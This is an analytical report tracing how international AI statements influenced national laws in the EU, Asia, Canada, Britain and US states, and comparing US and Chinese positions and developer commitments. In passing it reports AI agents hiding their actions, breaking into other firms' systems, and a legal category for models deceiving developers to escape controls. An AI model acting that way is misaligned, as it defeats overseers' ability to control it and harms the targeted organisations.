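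By October, finance ministers would have had reason to want an exercise even if the Évian statement had never mentioned AI. A wave of cyberattacks on Japanese companies had leaked the data of millions of people, and a similar series had hit banks and financial firms in South Korea, according to ABC Color's *La ministra de Finanzas de Japón dice que el G7 hará ejercicios* (2026). Nobody had confirmed that the attackers in Japan used AI, though experts thought it likely. In the week of the Bangkok meeting, the International Monetary Fund also warned that an AI-enabled attack on a critical financial service could undermine confidence.

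Katayama did not say when the ministers' deputies had started discussing the exercises, or who had asked them to. A dated agenda or proposal from the deputies would largely settle whether the leaders' request led to the exercises. If the deputies proposed exercises on AI before the summit, the idea cannot have come from the request. If they proposed them afterwards and cited the request as their authority, it was probably one of the causes. It would also help to know whether financial authorities outside the G7 began similar exercises that autumn without a request from a summit.

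If the Research Group chose to assess the Évian request, its analysts would probably list the Bangkok decision as an action by every member. They would not list the 18 May exercise or the ministers' agreement of the same day, because they count only what governments do after the summit. Those two events are the best evidence that the exercises might have happened without the request.

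## Whether national laws have followed the statements

The origins of a law are easier to trace than those of a cyber exercise, because legislators publish drafts, give reasons in preambles and argue in committee. An outsider can compare a statute with a summit text and see which wording came first. Laws also matter more to developers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) counts only one binding instrument among the international texts on AI, so the others can bind developers only after a legislature has put their content into law.

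Four questions apply to each law. Did it come after the statement? Does its text or drafting record cite or copy the statement? Were lawmakers already working on the change? Has the law survived a change of government? Timing alone proves very little, since almost every AI law now in force came after the 2019 OECD principles.

Similarity between documents can also mislead. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026), a study of governments' public lists of their own AI systems, warns that documents may look alike because officials face the same problems or have few words for describing AI. To identify how a policy spread, a researcher needs evidence of a link between the adopters, such as a borrowed template, technical help or shared experts.

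### The OECD's definition of AI

The clearest case of a law borrowing from an international statement is the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system. In 2019 the OECD described an AI system as a machine that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". The European Commission used the same phrase in its April 2021 proposal for the Act, although it tied the definition to a list of programming techniques. The OECD revised its wording in November 2023, and a month later EU negotiators agreed on the Act without the list. In both final texts, an AI system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The Act's preamble states that the definition should be closely aligned with the work of international organisations.

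The borrowing may have gone in both directions. The European Parliament's June 2023 version of the Act already contained the phrase "explicit or implicit objectives", which the OECD adopted five months later. EU officials and member states take part in the OECD's work, and the two revisions overlapped, so the OECD wording that the Act adopted came partly from people who were also writing the Act.

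Other legislatures have used the OECD's definition of AI. California's 2025 law on frontier models, SB 53, defines an AI model in almost the same words. South Korea's AI Basic Act refers to varying levels of autonomy and adaptability, and to predictions, recommendations and decisions that affect real and virtual environments. A 2020 US federal law copied most of the first version of the OECD's definition.

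The law firm White & Case reports more variation in definitions of AI. Britain and Japan have proposed their own, American states have proposed several that differ from one another, and China and Israel have no comprehensive definition. Even the EU's shared wording needed explaining, so the Commission published guidelines in February 2025 on what its definition covers.

A common definition helps a company that sells in several countries, because its lawyers can decide once whether a product counts as AI, but the definition does not affect how anyone tests a model.

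### What the EU took from Hiroshima and Seoul

The AI Act also requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate their models, assess and reduce "systemic risks", and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, according to *From Principles to Rules* (2024). Those duties look a lot like the Hiroshima code, but EU lawmakers started first. The member states added general-purpose AI to their draft in December 2022. On 11 May 2023, eight days before the Hiroshima summit opened, parliamentary committees voted for duties on the makers of large models.

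The negotiators did copy from the code when they described the risks, though. The Act's preamble attributes its list to "international approaches", and much of the list matches the Hiroshima code almost word for word, from weapons to models that copy themselves. Both lists end with an event whose effects could reach "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community", a phrase that two groups of drafters would not have arrived at separately. Part of the list is older than the code, since seven American companies had accepted similar wording in voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023.

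A preamble is not binding, but regulators and courts use it to interpret the articles. Some of the risks listed in the preamble were later included in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. The code requires every signatory with a model in the top class to assess four risks: weapons, hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

Independent experts wrote the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show developers how they could meet the broad duties in the AI Act. Companies can sign the code or prove compliance in some other way. The Act required the AI Office to take "international approaches" into account when it organised the drafting. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) compared the code's second draft with the Seoul commitments and found that both contained the core elements of the safety frameworks companies were already publishing.

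The table compares how the three texts word the duty to decide which risks are unacceptable and to stop when a risk reaches that level. The last column describes the final EU code.

| Part of the duty | Hiroshima code, 2023 | Seoul commitments, 2024 | EU code of practice, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Write a policy | Develop, apply and disclose risk management policies | Publish a safety framework | Adopt a "Safety and Security Framework" |
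| Set a limit | None | Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable | Define measurable tiers of risk, based on what a model can do, including at least one it has not reached |
| Respect the limit | Take "appropriate measures" | Do not develop or deploy if safeguards cannot keep the risk below the threshold | Continue development, release or use only if the risks are acceptable |
| Show the policy | Publish it | Publish it, apart from sensitive details | Give the AI Office the full text, and publish a summary where this helps to reduce the risk |
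| If the company fails | No penalty | No penalty | The Act behind the code allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Here the EU code follows the Seoul text step by step and takes little from Hiroshima. It also lets a regulator read the whole policy and ask questions. Companies still choose their own limits, but now they have to justify them to the regulator.

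Both derive from the policies that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2023, so the EU's experts could have drawn on those directly. But Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the drafting group on reducing technical risks, had also led the international scientific report on AI safety that governments commissioned at Bletchley. A link of this kind, which the study of AI registers looks for, makes it likely that the summits influenced the code, but it doesn't show how much.

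The EU code requires less public disclosure than the Seoul commitments. A company that promised at Seoul to publish its framework can comply with the EU code by giving it to the AI Office. Mistral signed both texts and had published no framework by December 2025. If it has a model in the top class, it must give the AI Office a framework, but the public may never see it. Meta refused to sign the EU code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

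The code's effect on what companies do outside Europe is disputed. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) sets out both arguments. The sceptical argument is that a company can sell the same trained model everywhere and give European customers more paperwork, which costs little. The opposing argument is that the code's safety measures mostly apply to the model itself, and preparing a separate model for each market would be expensive, so signatories may apply the EU's rules worldwide. If they do, European law will have spread a norm for releasing models that began in the companies' own policies and the Seoul text.

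After a new European Parliament took office in 2024, the Digital Omnibus postponed the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, but the duties on general-purpose models had already taken effect in August 2025.

### Japan and South Korea

Before it hosted the Hiroshima summit, Japan relied almost entirely on guidance for its AI policy. Members of the ruling party began pressing for legislation in early 2024, and parliament passed the country's first AI law in May 2025. The law mainly promotes AI research and use, but it also directs the government to prepare guidelines consistent with international norms. Those norms most likely include the Hiroshima principles, since Japan led the process that produced them and had already incorporated them into its guidance for businesses in April 2024.

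The law has little effect on developers. Companies must cooperate with the government, which can investigate harmful cases and give advice, but the law contains no fines. It requires the government to write guidance based on international texts, which the government was already doing, and the guidance is still voluntary. The law has remained in force since a new prime minister took office in October 2025, although the new prime minister is from the same party as the one who passed it.

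South Korea's AI Basic Act survived a change of government. The National Assembly passed it in December 2024, twelve days after impeaching President Yoon Suk Yeol, whose government had hosted the Seoul summit. The main opposition party won the presidency in June 2025, and the law took effect on schedule in January 2026.

South Korea's AI Basic Act requires operators of AI systems trained with very large amounts of computing power to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and to have a way of monitoring and responding to safety incidents. The Hiroshima code recommends much the same, but Korean legislators had been introducing AI bills since 2020, before the code existed. A committee had merged several of them by early 2023, and the merged bill lapsed when the Assembly's term ended, a week after the Seoul summit. The summit probably gave the new Assembly a reason to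 hurry. However, the Act does not mention the Seoul commitments, and its largest fine, 30 million won (roughly $20,000), is too small to worry a frontier developer.

The Seoul ministers had also promised to work out thresholds for severe risk together, so the limits in later laws are a good test of that promise. Legislators chose a cruder measure, the number of operations used to train a model, and set different limits. The EU presumes systemic risk above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, while South Korea and California both use 10<sup>26</sup>, ten times higher. A model trained with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would face the EU's extra duties but not those of South Korea or California. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had already used the higher figure, and none of the summit texts contains either number.

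The EU requires the largest developers to evaluate their models, but neither Asian law does. Schwab and colleagues surveyed the rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, counting the EU as one, as they stood on 30 July 2026. Outside the EU, they found no binding duty on developers to evaluate their models. South Korea asks for a risk assessment, which a company could base on tests or on judgement.

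### Canada

Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of a larger bill, before any of the statements on frontier AI. An international text influenced the drafting in late 2023, when the minister proposed amendments that would have brought the Act's definition of AI closer to the OECD's. The amendments would also have added duties for general-purpose systems. The bill died in January 2025 when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau suspended Parliament before resigning, and Mark Carney's government chose not to revive it in the same form.

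Canada also published a voluntary code for developers of advanced generative AI in September 2023, a month before the G7 code came out. Canadian officials were helping to negotiate the G7 text at the time, and they presented their code as a contribution to that work. The Canadian code was also meant to cover the period until the bill became law, but the bill did not pass.

Carney signed the September 2026 call for mandatory testing before release, and Canada signed the Paris declaration two months later. The failed bill might have given his government the power to make the same demands in Canada.

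### Britain

Britain hosted the first AI summit and has the best-known testing institute, but it had no law on frontier models by autumn 2026. In July 2024, the new Labour government said that it would bring in a law with duties for companies building the strongest AI models. More than a year and a half later, Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* criticised the continued lack of a bill or consultation. The government's legislative programme of May 2026 again had no AI bill, which Mondaq's *King's Speech 2026* (2026) called a "conspicuous" absence. After Labour's Andy Burnham became prime minister, Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* still found no progress on legislation. One Labour MP has proposed a ban on superintelligent AI, but bills from individual members rarely become law.

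The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the government's approach in a speech that October, citing the Industrial Revolution. He argued that Parliament's early laws to protect children in factories achieved little until the state appointed inspectors in 1833. Protection requires "institutions with deep expertise to act", he said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), and he promised to legislate "wherever necessary". His point about enforcement is fair, but the factory inspectors had laws to enforce. The AI Security Institute has no statutory power, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, and other regulators cannot stop the release of a dangerous system.

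On 19 October, a week after the speech, the government added a clause to a cyber security bill that was already close to passing. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the clause is meant to help understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with detailed rules and a consultation to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the clause much more broadly. If an energy company or data centre relies on a model, the developer could count as a critical supplier, wherever it is based. Ministers could then inspect the developer, order it to test its models and penalise it for refusing.

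Smith objects that the government introduced such a power at the last stage, when Parliament had perhaps one day to examine it. She also worries that Britain, which depends on foreign models, will get them later. In the research she cites, by the Centre for the Governance of AI, developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Those figures are weak evidence against an AI law, since Britain had no such law when those releases were delayed or withheld. At most, the EU's AI rules could account for the four-point difference between Britain and the EU, and the EU's strict rules on data and competition could also explain some of it.

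Nothing connects the clause to the Bletchley Declaration, which was three years old by then. The clause is about AI-enabled cyber attacks, which fits the break-in at Hugging Face three months earlier much better.

In November, the Commons committee on business and science called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* lists the ten gaps the committee found, including no legal right of access to models, no compulsory reporting of incidents and no power to halt dangerous training. The committee also heard that companies still set and judge their own thresholds. It wants ministers to decide how much risk is acceptable and a new regulator, separate from the institute, to enforce that limit.

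Burnham gave MPs his own list of aims on 30 November, when he asked for a G20 agreement. He wants humans to stay in control, developers to disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts to assess how companies manage those risks, and the public to benefit from AI. IBTimes UK reports that he hopes leaders will adopt a "Manchester Compact" at the summit he is due to host in November 2027. The committee had just identified incident reporting and independent assessment as gaps in British law, so Britain is asking other countries to agree to measures it doesn't yet require itself. An international agreement might help Burnham get a bill through Parliament, or ministers might delay legislation for another year on the grounds that the problem needs a global answer.

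### California and New York

California has done more than any other American state to turn the companies' promises into duties. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect the following January. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue that has trained a model above the compute threshold must publish a safety framework and keep to it. The framework has to cover:

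- the capability thresholds the company uses to spot a catastrophic risk;
- its safeguards, and how it reviews them before deciding to deploy a model;
- its use of outside evaluators;
- the security of unreleased model weights;
- risks from models it uses only internally.

Most of that list overlaps with the commitments signed at Seoul. But the bill's findings describe these frameworks as an industry best practice that major developers had adopted voluntarily, rather than as a result of the summit, and give the uneven quality of the developers' reporting as a reason for a law. California's legislators had also started before Seoul, with SB 1047, a bill introduced in February 2024 that Governor Newsom vetoed that September.

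The Seoul commitments may still have influenced SB 53 indirectly. They gave Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI a deadline for publishing a framework, so by the time legislators took up the bill, they could call the practice common in the industry. That would have been much harder with only three companies as precedent, though nobody can say whether the bill would still have passed.

California left out the Seoul text's promise to stop, so no provision obliges a company to hold back a model that crosses its threshold. If a company writes such a promise into its framework, the state can fine it up to $1 million per violation for breaking it. The maximum fine is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest developer covered, and far less for the largest. The company can also delete the promise if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. In February 2026, weeks after the law took effect,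 Anthropic rewrote its framework and gave up its pledge to pause, which the law did not prohibit.

SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it approaches using national and international standards and industry best practice in its framework, but does not require it to follow any of them. There are hardly any published international standards for testing dangerous capabilities, though the clause may matter more in a few years.

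New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which is close to what the companies had promised at Seoul. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended Act, which takes effect in January 2027, mostly follows California's wording and drops that ban. It requires developers to report a serious incident within 72 hours, compared with the 15 days California normally allows.

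New York therefore modeled its Act on another state's statute. Hochul presented it as building on California's framework, and she had a domestic reason to do so, because developers had complained for two years about having to obey a different law in every state.

California and the EU define incidents differently. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison by Gomez and others, who found that California's two central terms, "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident", have no direct counterpart in the EU's rules. Neither regime requires companies to report near misses. Three of California's four kinds of critical incident require a death, an injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents hid what they were doing in July, but whether their break-in met that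 test is a legal question. The two sets of categories would probably be more alike if legislators in Sacramento and Brussels had worked from the same international text on incidents.

### Counting policies instead of reading them

The best evidence that statements work in general would come from many countries, and the OECD has published some. According to *How countries are implementing the OECD Principles for Trustworthy AI*, only a few countries had national AI strategies in 2017. By May 2023, governments had reported more than 930 policy initiatives in 71 jurisdictions. An OECD text published by the Austrian Federal Chancellery concludes that the countries adhering to the principles are implementing them. It says the main way to track this is a survey of national AI policies, updated twice a year.

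That method can't separate AI policies that governments adopted because of the principles from those they adopted for other reasons. ChatGPT's release, economic competition and lobbying all occurred in the same years. Governments also write AI policies without signing up to the principles. The principles have 47 adherents, so at least 24 of the 71 jurisdictions that reported AI policies had not adhered.

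Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, searched for every national AI strategy, found 95 countries with one, and coded 74 documents that were available in English. They recorded whether each document contained a given goal, method or principle, and charted the totals by year. Support for national research appears in 71 of the 74, and ethical use of AI in 68. Human rights appear as a goal in only 23, and fewer than 30 concentrate on legislation and regulation.

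Mentions of explainability and reliability in the strategies rise after 2020. The OECD principles of May 2019 include both ideas and may have contributed to the rise. But only eight of the strategies in the yearly counts date from 2017 or 2018, so there is almost no earlier baseline for comparison. Researchers were also discussing explainability long before the OECD adopted it. Faveri and Bhasin measure how similar the strategies are and do not claim to have found the cause.

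A comparison of national and regional AI strategies found the closest match between the African Union's strategy and those of its members. The Union adopted its strategy in 2024, so national strategies from before then can't have followed it. The Union may have written down what its members already wanted.

Counts of legal requirements have a similar limit. Digital Policy Alert sorted national AI rules under the OECD's principles and found that safety accounts for about 20% of requirements across jurisdictions. More than 30% of China's requirements concern fairness, and over 25% of those in countries other than the three big economic powers concern transparency. The researchers applied these categories themselves, so a law may fit one even if its drafters did not have the OECD in mind.

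Most of this activity is also not legally binding. *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World* (2022) assembled 100 statements of AI principles from 29 countries, but the 121 guidelines, standards and tools it found for putting principles into practice came from only 14 countries. Schwab and colleagues found a similar gap four years later. Sixteen of their twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of four areas (risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting), yet only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI, and the careful definitions were mostly in non-binding strategies and guidance.

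This pattern would appear if international statements spread vocabulary more easily than duties, but also if every government had independently found it easier to write a strategy than a statute. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing national policies, including those of Japan, South Korea, Britain and the EU, by how well they cover serious risks and how ready they are to be implemented. Such a score would show which governments have strong rules, but finding out why they adopted them would require separate evidence.

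None of these studies isolates the effect of the statements. A study that did would compare how laws changed in countries that adhered to the OECD principles with how they changed in similar countries that did not. Suppose that 10% of each group had rules on testing AI in 2018, and that by 2026 the share had risen to 60% among adherents and 45% among the others. Then 35 points of the adherents' 50-point increase would have happened anyway, and the remaining 15 points would be a first estimate of the effect.

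Even that estimate would be uncertain. Selection could make the effect look too large, as with the IMF obligation. But some of the comparison countries endorsed very similar principles through the G20 in 2019, which would make the effect look too small. With 47 adherents and only a handful of binding laws on frontier models, there may be too few cases for any statistical method to settle the question, and the drafting history of each law remains better evidence.

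### A verdict for each case

In the table, "copied" means wording from an international text appears in the law. "Influenced" means the law has a documented link to a statement, or a plausible indirect one, but much of its content came from elsewhere. "Coincided" means a similar measure appeared around the same time, without a link strong enough to credit the statement. "No effect" means no law on the subject followed.

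| Case | After the statement? | Cites or copies it? | Already under way? | Survived a change of government? | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, definition of AI | Yes | Copies the OECD, and the preamble points to international organisations | The Act was, and the two definitions developed together | Yes, a new Parliament | Copied |
| EU AI Act, duties on the most capable models | Partly | The preamble copies Hiroshima's list of risks | Yes, since 2022 | Yes, a new Parliament | Influenced |
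| EU code of practice, 2025 | Yes | Follows the steps of the Seoul text | Company frameworks were | Not yet tested | Influenced |
| Japan's AI law, 2025 | Yes | Calls for guidelines in keeping with international norms | No | New prime minister, same party | Influenced |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Yes | Definition close to the OECD's, but no mention of the Seoul commitments | Yes, since 2020 | Yes, a new president from the rival party | Definition copied; safety duties coincided |
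| Canada's voluntary code, 2023 | After the Hiroshima summit, before its code | Presented as a contribution to the G7's work | Yes | Yes, but still voluntary | Coincided |
| Canada's AI bill | No | Proposed amendments moved towards the OECD's definition | Yes | No | No effect |
| Britain, law on frontier models | No law by autumn 2026 | – | Promised in 2024 | The promise has outlived one prime minister, without a bill | No effect |
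| California's SB 53 | Yes | Copies the OECD's definition; cites the companies' frameworks, not Seoul | Yes, since early 2024 | Not yet tested | Influenced, through the companies |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | Mostly follows California | Yes | Not yet tested | Coincided |

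## The United States and China: what they sign and what they refuse

A national law applies to a developer only where that developer operates or sells, and most of the leading developers are based in the United States or China. A statement on frontier models can cover much of the industry only if one of those governments backs it, and nearly all of the industry only if both do.

| Text | United States | China |
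| --- | --- | --- |
| Charlevoix vision, 2018 | Agreed | Not a G7 member |
| OECD AI Principles, 2019 | Adopted | Endorsed the G20 version |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Agreed | Agreed |
| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Refused | Signed |
| G7 leaders' texts, 2025 and 2026 | Agreed | Not a G7 member |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
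| Paris declaration, November 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign |

The Bletchley Declaration is the only text on frontier models in the table that both the United States and China accepted, and it called for little beyond research and further meetings.

### Washington's reasons

U.S. administrations of both parties have supported international statements on AI. President Trump's first administration joined the Charlevoix vision and the OECD principles, and President Biden's signed at Bletchley and Seoul. All the U.S. refusals have come from Trump's second administration, which also agreed to the G7 texts of 2025 and 2026.

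At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance told delegations that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". A year later Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, said "We totally reject global governance of AI", as quoted in EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026). Kratsios had welcomed the OECD principles on America's behalf in 2019. In November 2026 Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He also called AI "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that needed watching.

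These remarks contain two objections, that rules slow the industry down and that foreigners would write them. The second explains the signing record fairly well. The G7 leaders' texts of 2025 and 2026 needed American consent and gave nobody power over an American company. The September call, by contrast, asks UN members to explore a new institution.

Fear of an outside regulator is a weak explanation for why the United States did not sign the Paris declaration of November 2026. The declaration creates no institution and defers to national authorities on safety standards, so Washington would have kept control of its own standards.

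### What Washington did instead

The federal government has been much readier to act alone. On 12 June 2026, three days before the Évian summit, it issued the order on foreign users that led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 worldwide. Officials cited national security, and according to Bitter, users had no advance notice. No summit text has had a comparable effect on a frontier model.

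Mythos finds flaws in computer code. A bank can use it to repair its systems, but an attacker could use it to break into them, so officials had a real security concern. But Trump also attacked Anthropic on social media as "radical left" and "woke", according to The National, which made it harder for outsiders to tell a security judgement from a political quarrel.

European leaders arrived at Évian wanting guaranteed access to the best models. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told the working lunch that sharing them was in the "mutual interest" of both sides, since their financial systems are connected. The proposed answer was a "trusted partners" scheme, which would let partner countries and companies use the models to build defences against rivals such as China. Macron expected progress within weeks, but by mid-July Bitter could cite only reports of the programme.

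Trusted-partner status would determine who may use a model without requiring anyone to test it first, though a government with early access could run its own tests. The order also gave allies a reason to spend money on reducing their reliance on the United States. Bitter describes European and national programmes in AI and other technologies that direct hundreds of billions of dollars towards that aim.

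Washington's measures on safety itself are voluntary. Developers choose whether to take part in the federal process under Executive Order 14409, and six companies chose to sign the White House accord of 29 September 2026. They are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. On 3 December officials met them to set dates, which CNA (2026) lists from a White House statement:

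- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. It will also announce a process for controls that stop models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways".
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls. An independent committee of its board "will aim to" meet by the same day to review compliance.

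The accord now has more deadlines than any international text compared earlier. Its subject is also well chosen, since models from two of the six companies broke into other firms' systems this year.

The weakness is that each company picks its own auditor, writes its own standards and appoints its own committee. The auditor may also start work a month before there are any standards to audit against. CNA's summary of the milestones includes no promise to publish the auditors' findings and no test result that would delay a release. None of the deadlines had passed by early December, so the first evidence of compliance will be whether the companies have six named auditors in January.

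### China's record and its own proposals

Beijing presents itself as the more willing partner. In October 2023, President Xi Jinping launched a Global AI Governance Initiative, which calls for all countries to have equal rights to develop AI and for testing based on risk level. In July 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build their AI capacity. A year later, China's premier proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, likely to be based in Shanghai. In Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

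China backs the UN more consistently than any other body. When a reporter asked in September 2026 whether talks with the United States would be enough to govern AI, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that the UN should be the "main channel", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China took the same position on military AI with the Netherlands. After talks in Beijing, the two foreign ministers backed multilateral rules and a role for the UN, according to Sada El-Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Egyptian report that draws on the South China Morning Post.

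China's preference for the UN may be sincere, but it also clearly serves China's interests. Developing countries are the majority in the General Assembly, whereas the G7 and its offshoots leave China out.

China has signed less than its speeches suggest. It did not sign either of the two most specific government texts, the Seoul ministers' statement promising thresholds for severe risks and the Paris declaration of November 2026. It did sign the Paris statement of February 2025, which had no thresholds. On this evidence, the US and Chinese governments are closer than they sound, since both avoid texts that would let outsiders judge how their developers test.

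Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register before offering the public generative AI services that could influence public opinion. The assessment mostly covers what a chatbot will say, including about politics. It could identify a model that explains how to make a weapon, but it was not designed to measure whether an agent can break out of a test environment.

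### The US–China dialogue

Trump and Xi agreed in Washington in September 2026 on regular talks about AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Officials had already held a first session during the eighth round of trade negotiations, the Chinese commerce ministry announced on 24 September (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led it, according to the Taiwanese report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (UDN). The session was the first only on the trade track, since American and Chinese officials had met on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under Biden.

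The governments describe the new arrangement differently. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, uses the White House's name for it, the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The Chinese foreign ministry kept to "artificial intelligence" and said it "respects the US side's wording", as quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

UDN reports that the next session was due on 27 November. Press coverage up to early December does not appear to mention it, so it may have been postponed or held quietly. Only one session is therefore certain, and neither side has published any result beyond the incident channel and the plan to meet again.

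On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The G7's texts have the least detail on this subject. Two weeks later the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a Chinese opinion piece, that the next topic should be what developers must do before release. Because both a Treasury secretary and a writer in the Chinese financial press have raised the subject, it is at least open to discussion.

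The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi asked for coordination to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. According to the Chinese account, Trump also called for cooperation, on the same day that he spoke against global rules. EconoTimes notes that the account contains no specific safety mechanism. Bessent then told CNBC that the two men had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA did not find this agreement in any of the written statements released after the talks, so it rests on his interview. Biden and Xi had reached a much narrower understanding in November 2024, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put it in writing.

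The AI dialogue runs alongside negotiations on tariffs, so a quarrel over trade could also stop it. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, and the trade truce expires in January, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports. On the other hand, Bessent and He have their presidents' attention, which a separate committee of AI officials might not have.

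### Which developers each text reaches

The table covers thirteen leading developers. A "yes" under Hiroshima means that the company filed at least one report on the OECD's form.

| Developer | Hiroshima report | Seoul commitments | Paris declaration, 2026 | White House accord |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
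| Meta | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| xAI | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Mistral AI | Pledged | Yes | Yes | No |
| Zhipu AI | No | Yes | No | No |
| MiniMax | No | Yes | No | No |
| Alibaba | No | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No | No |
| Moonshot AI | No | No | No | No |
| **Share of the thirteen** | 5 (38%) | 10 (77%) | 4 (31%) | 5 (38%) |

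These shares count companies, a crude measure of frontier development. Computing power would be a better measure, but developers disclose too little about it. The shares also depend on which companies are included, and adding more Chinese firms would lower every figure.

The results differ when the count includes only the five American laboratories at the top of the table. The Seoul commitments and the White House accord each cover all five, the Hiroshima reports cover three, and the Paris declaration covers two. If those five laboratories do most frontier AI work, the accord covers most of that work without any other country's signature.

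The Seoul figure also looks better than it should, because only seven of the ten developers had published a safety framework by December 2025. Still, Seoul is the only one of the four texts with any Chinese signatures. BetaKit doubted that the Paris declaration could be effective without the two countries leading the race, and the fact that it covers four developers in thirteen gives that doubt some support.

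### The competition argument

The usual argument against signing is that safety measures take time, rivals outside the agreement will not adopt them, and a country that signs therefore falls behind. Trump made a similar argument in September, when he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Nobody seems to have measured any of these three claims directly, but there is enough evidence to test each one.

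Real safety steps delay releases, for example when a developer waits for outside testers or repairs a safeguard they have broken. How much the delay matters depends on whether training also has to wait. Suppose testing delays every release by three weeks, but the company goes on training its next model in the meantime. It stays three weeks behind where it would have been, and the delays don't add up from one model to the next. Against a rival six months behind, it loses about a ninth of its lead. The lag grows only if testing also holds up training, as a promise to halt development would.

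Most of the statements don't require even the three weeks. The Paris declaration, for instance, calls for outside evaluation only "where appropriate". The administration has asked six companies to hire auditors and write new controls, so it evidently thinks some safety work is worth the time.

**Rivals outside the agreement will not take the same steps.** The evidence for this is stronger in China's case, since SaferAI found in 2025 that no Chinese developer had published a safety framework. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, did sign domestic safety commitments in December 2024, but outsiders have few ways to check whether they are keeping them. Bessent also says that "dangerous" Chinese models are already being used in cyberattacks and that an American lead is the best defence.

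A rival outside an agreement may still take the steps it requires. Google did not sign in Paris, but it publishes a framework with thresholds and has accepted the White House's controls. China has not refused any offer to exchange equal obligations. The closest thing to such an offer is the September channel, which Beijing accepted.

Signing a statement makes a country lose ground to a rival only if the text requires something burdensome that the country would not have done otherwise, and earlier sections found few statements like that. A binding rule to hold models back would have this effect if it applied only to American companies. The argument that signing loses ground also assumes that skipping tests is an advantage whatever a rival promises. If so, it is reasonable to refuse a strict text without inspections, but the same argument is a poor reason to refuse a text that asks for disclosure.

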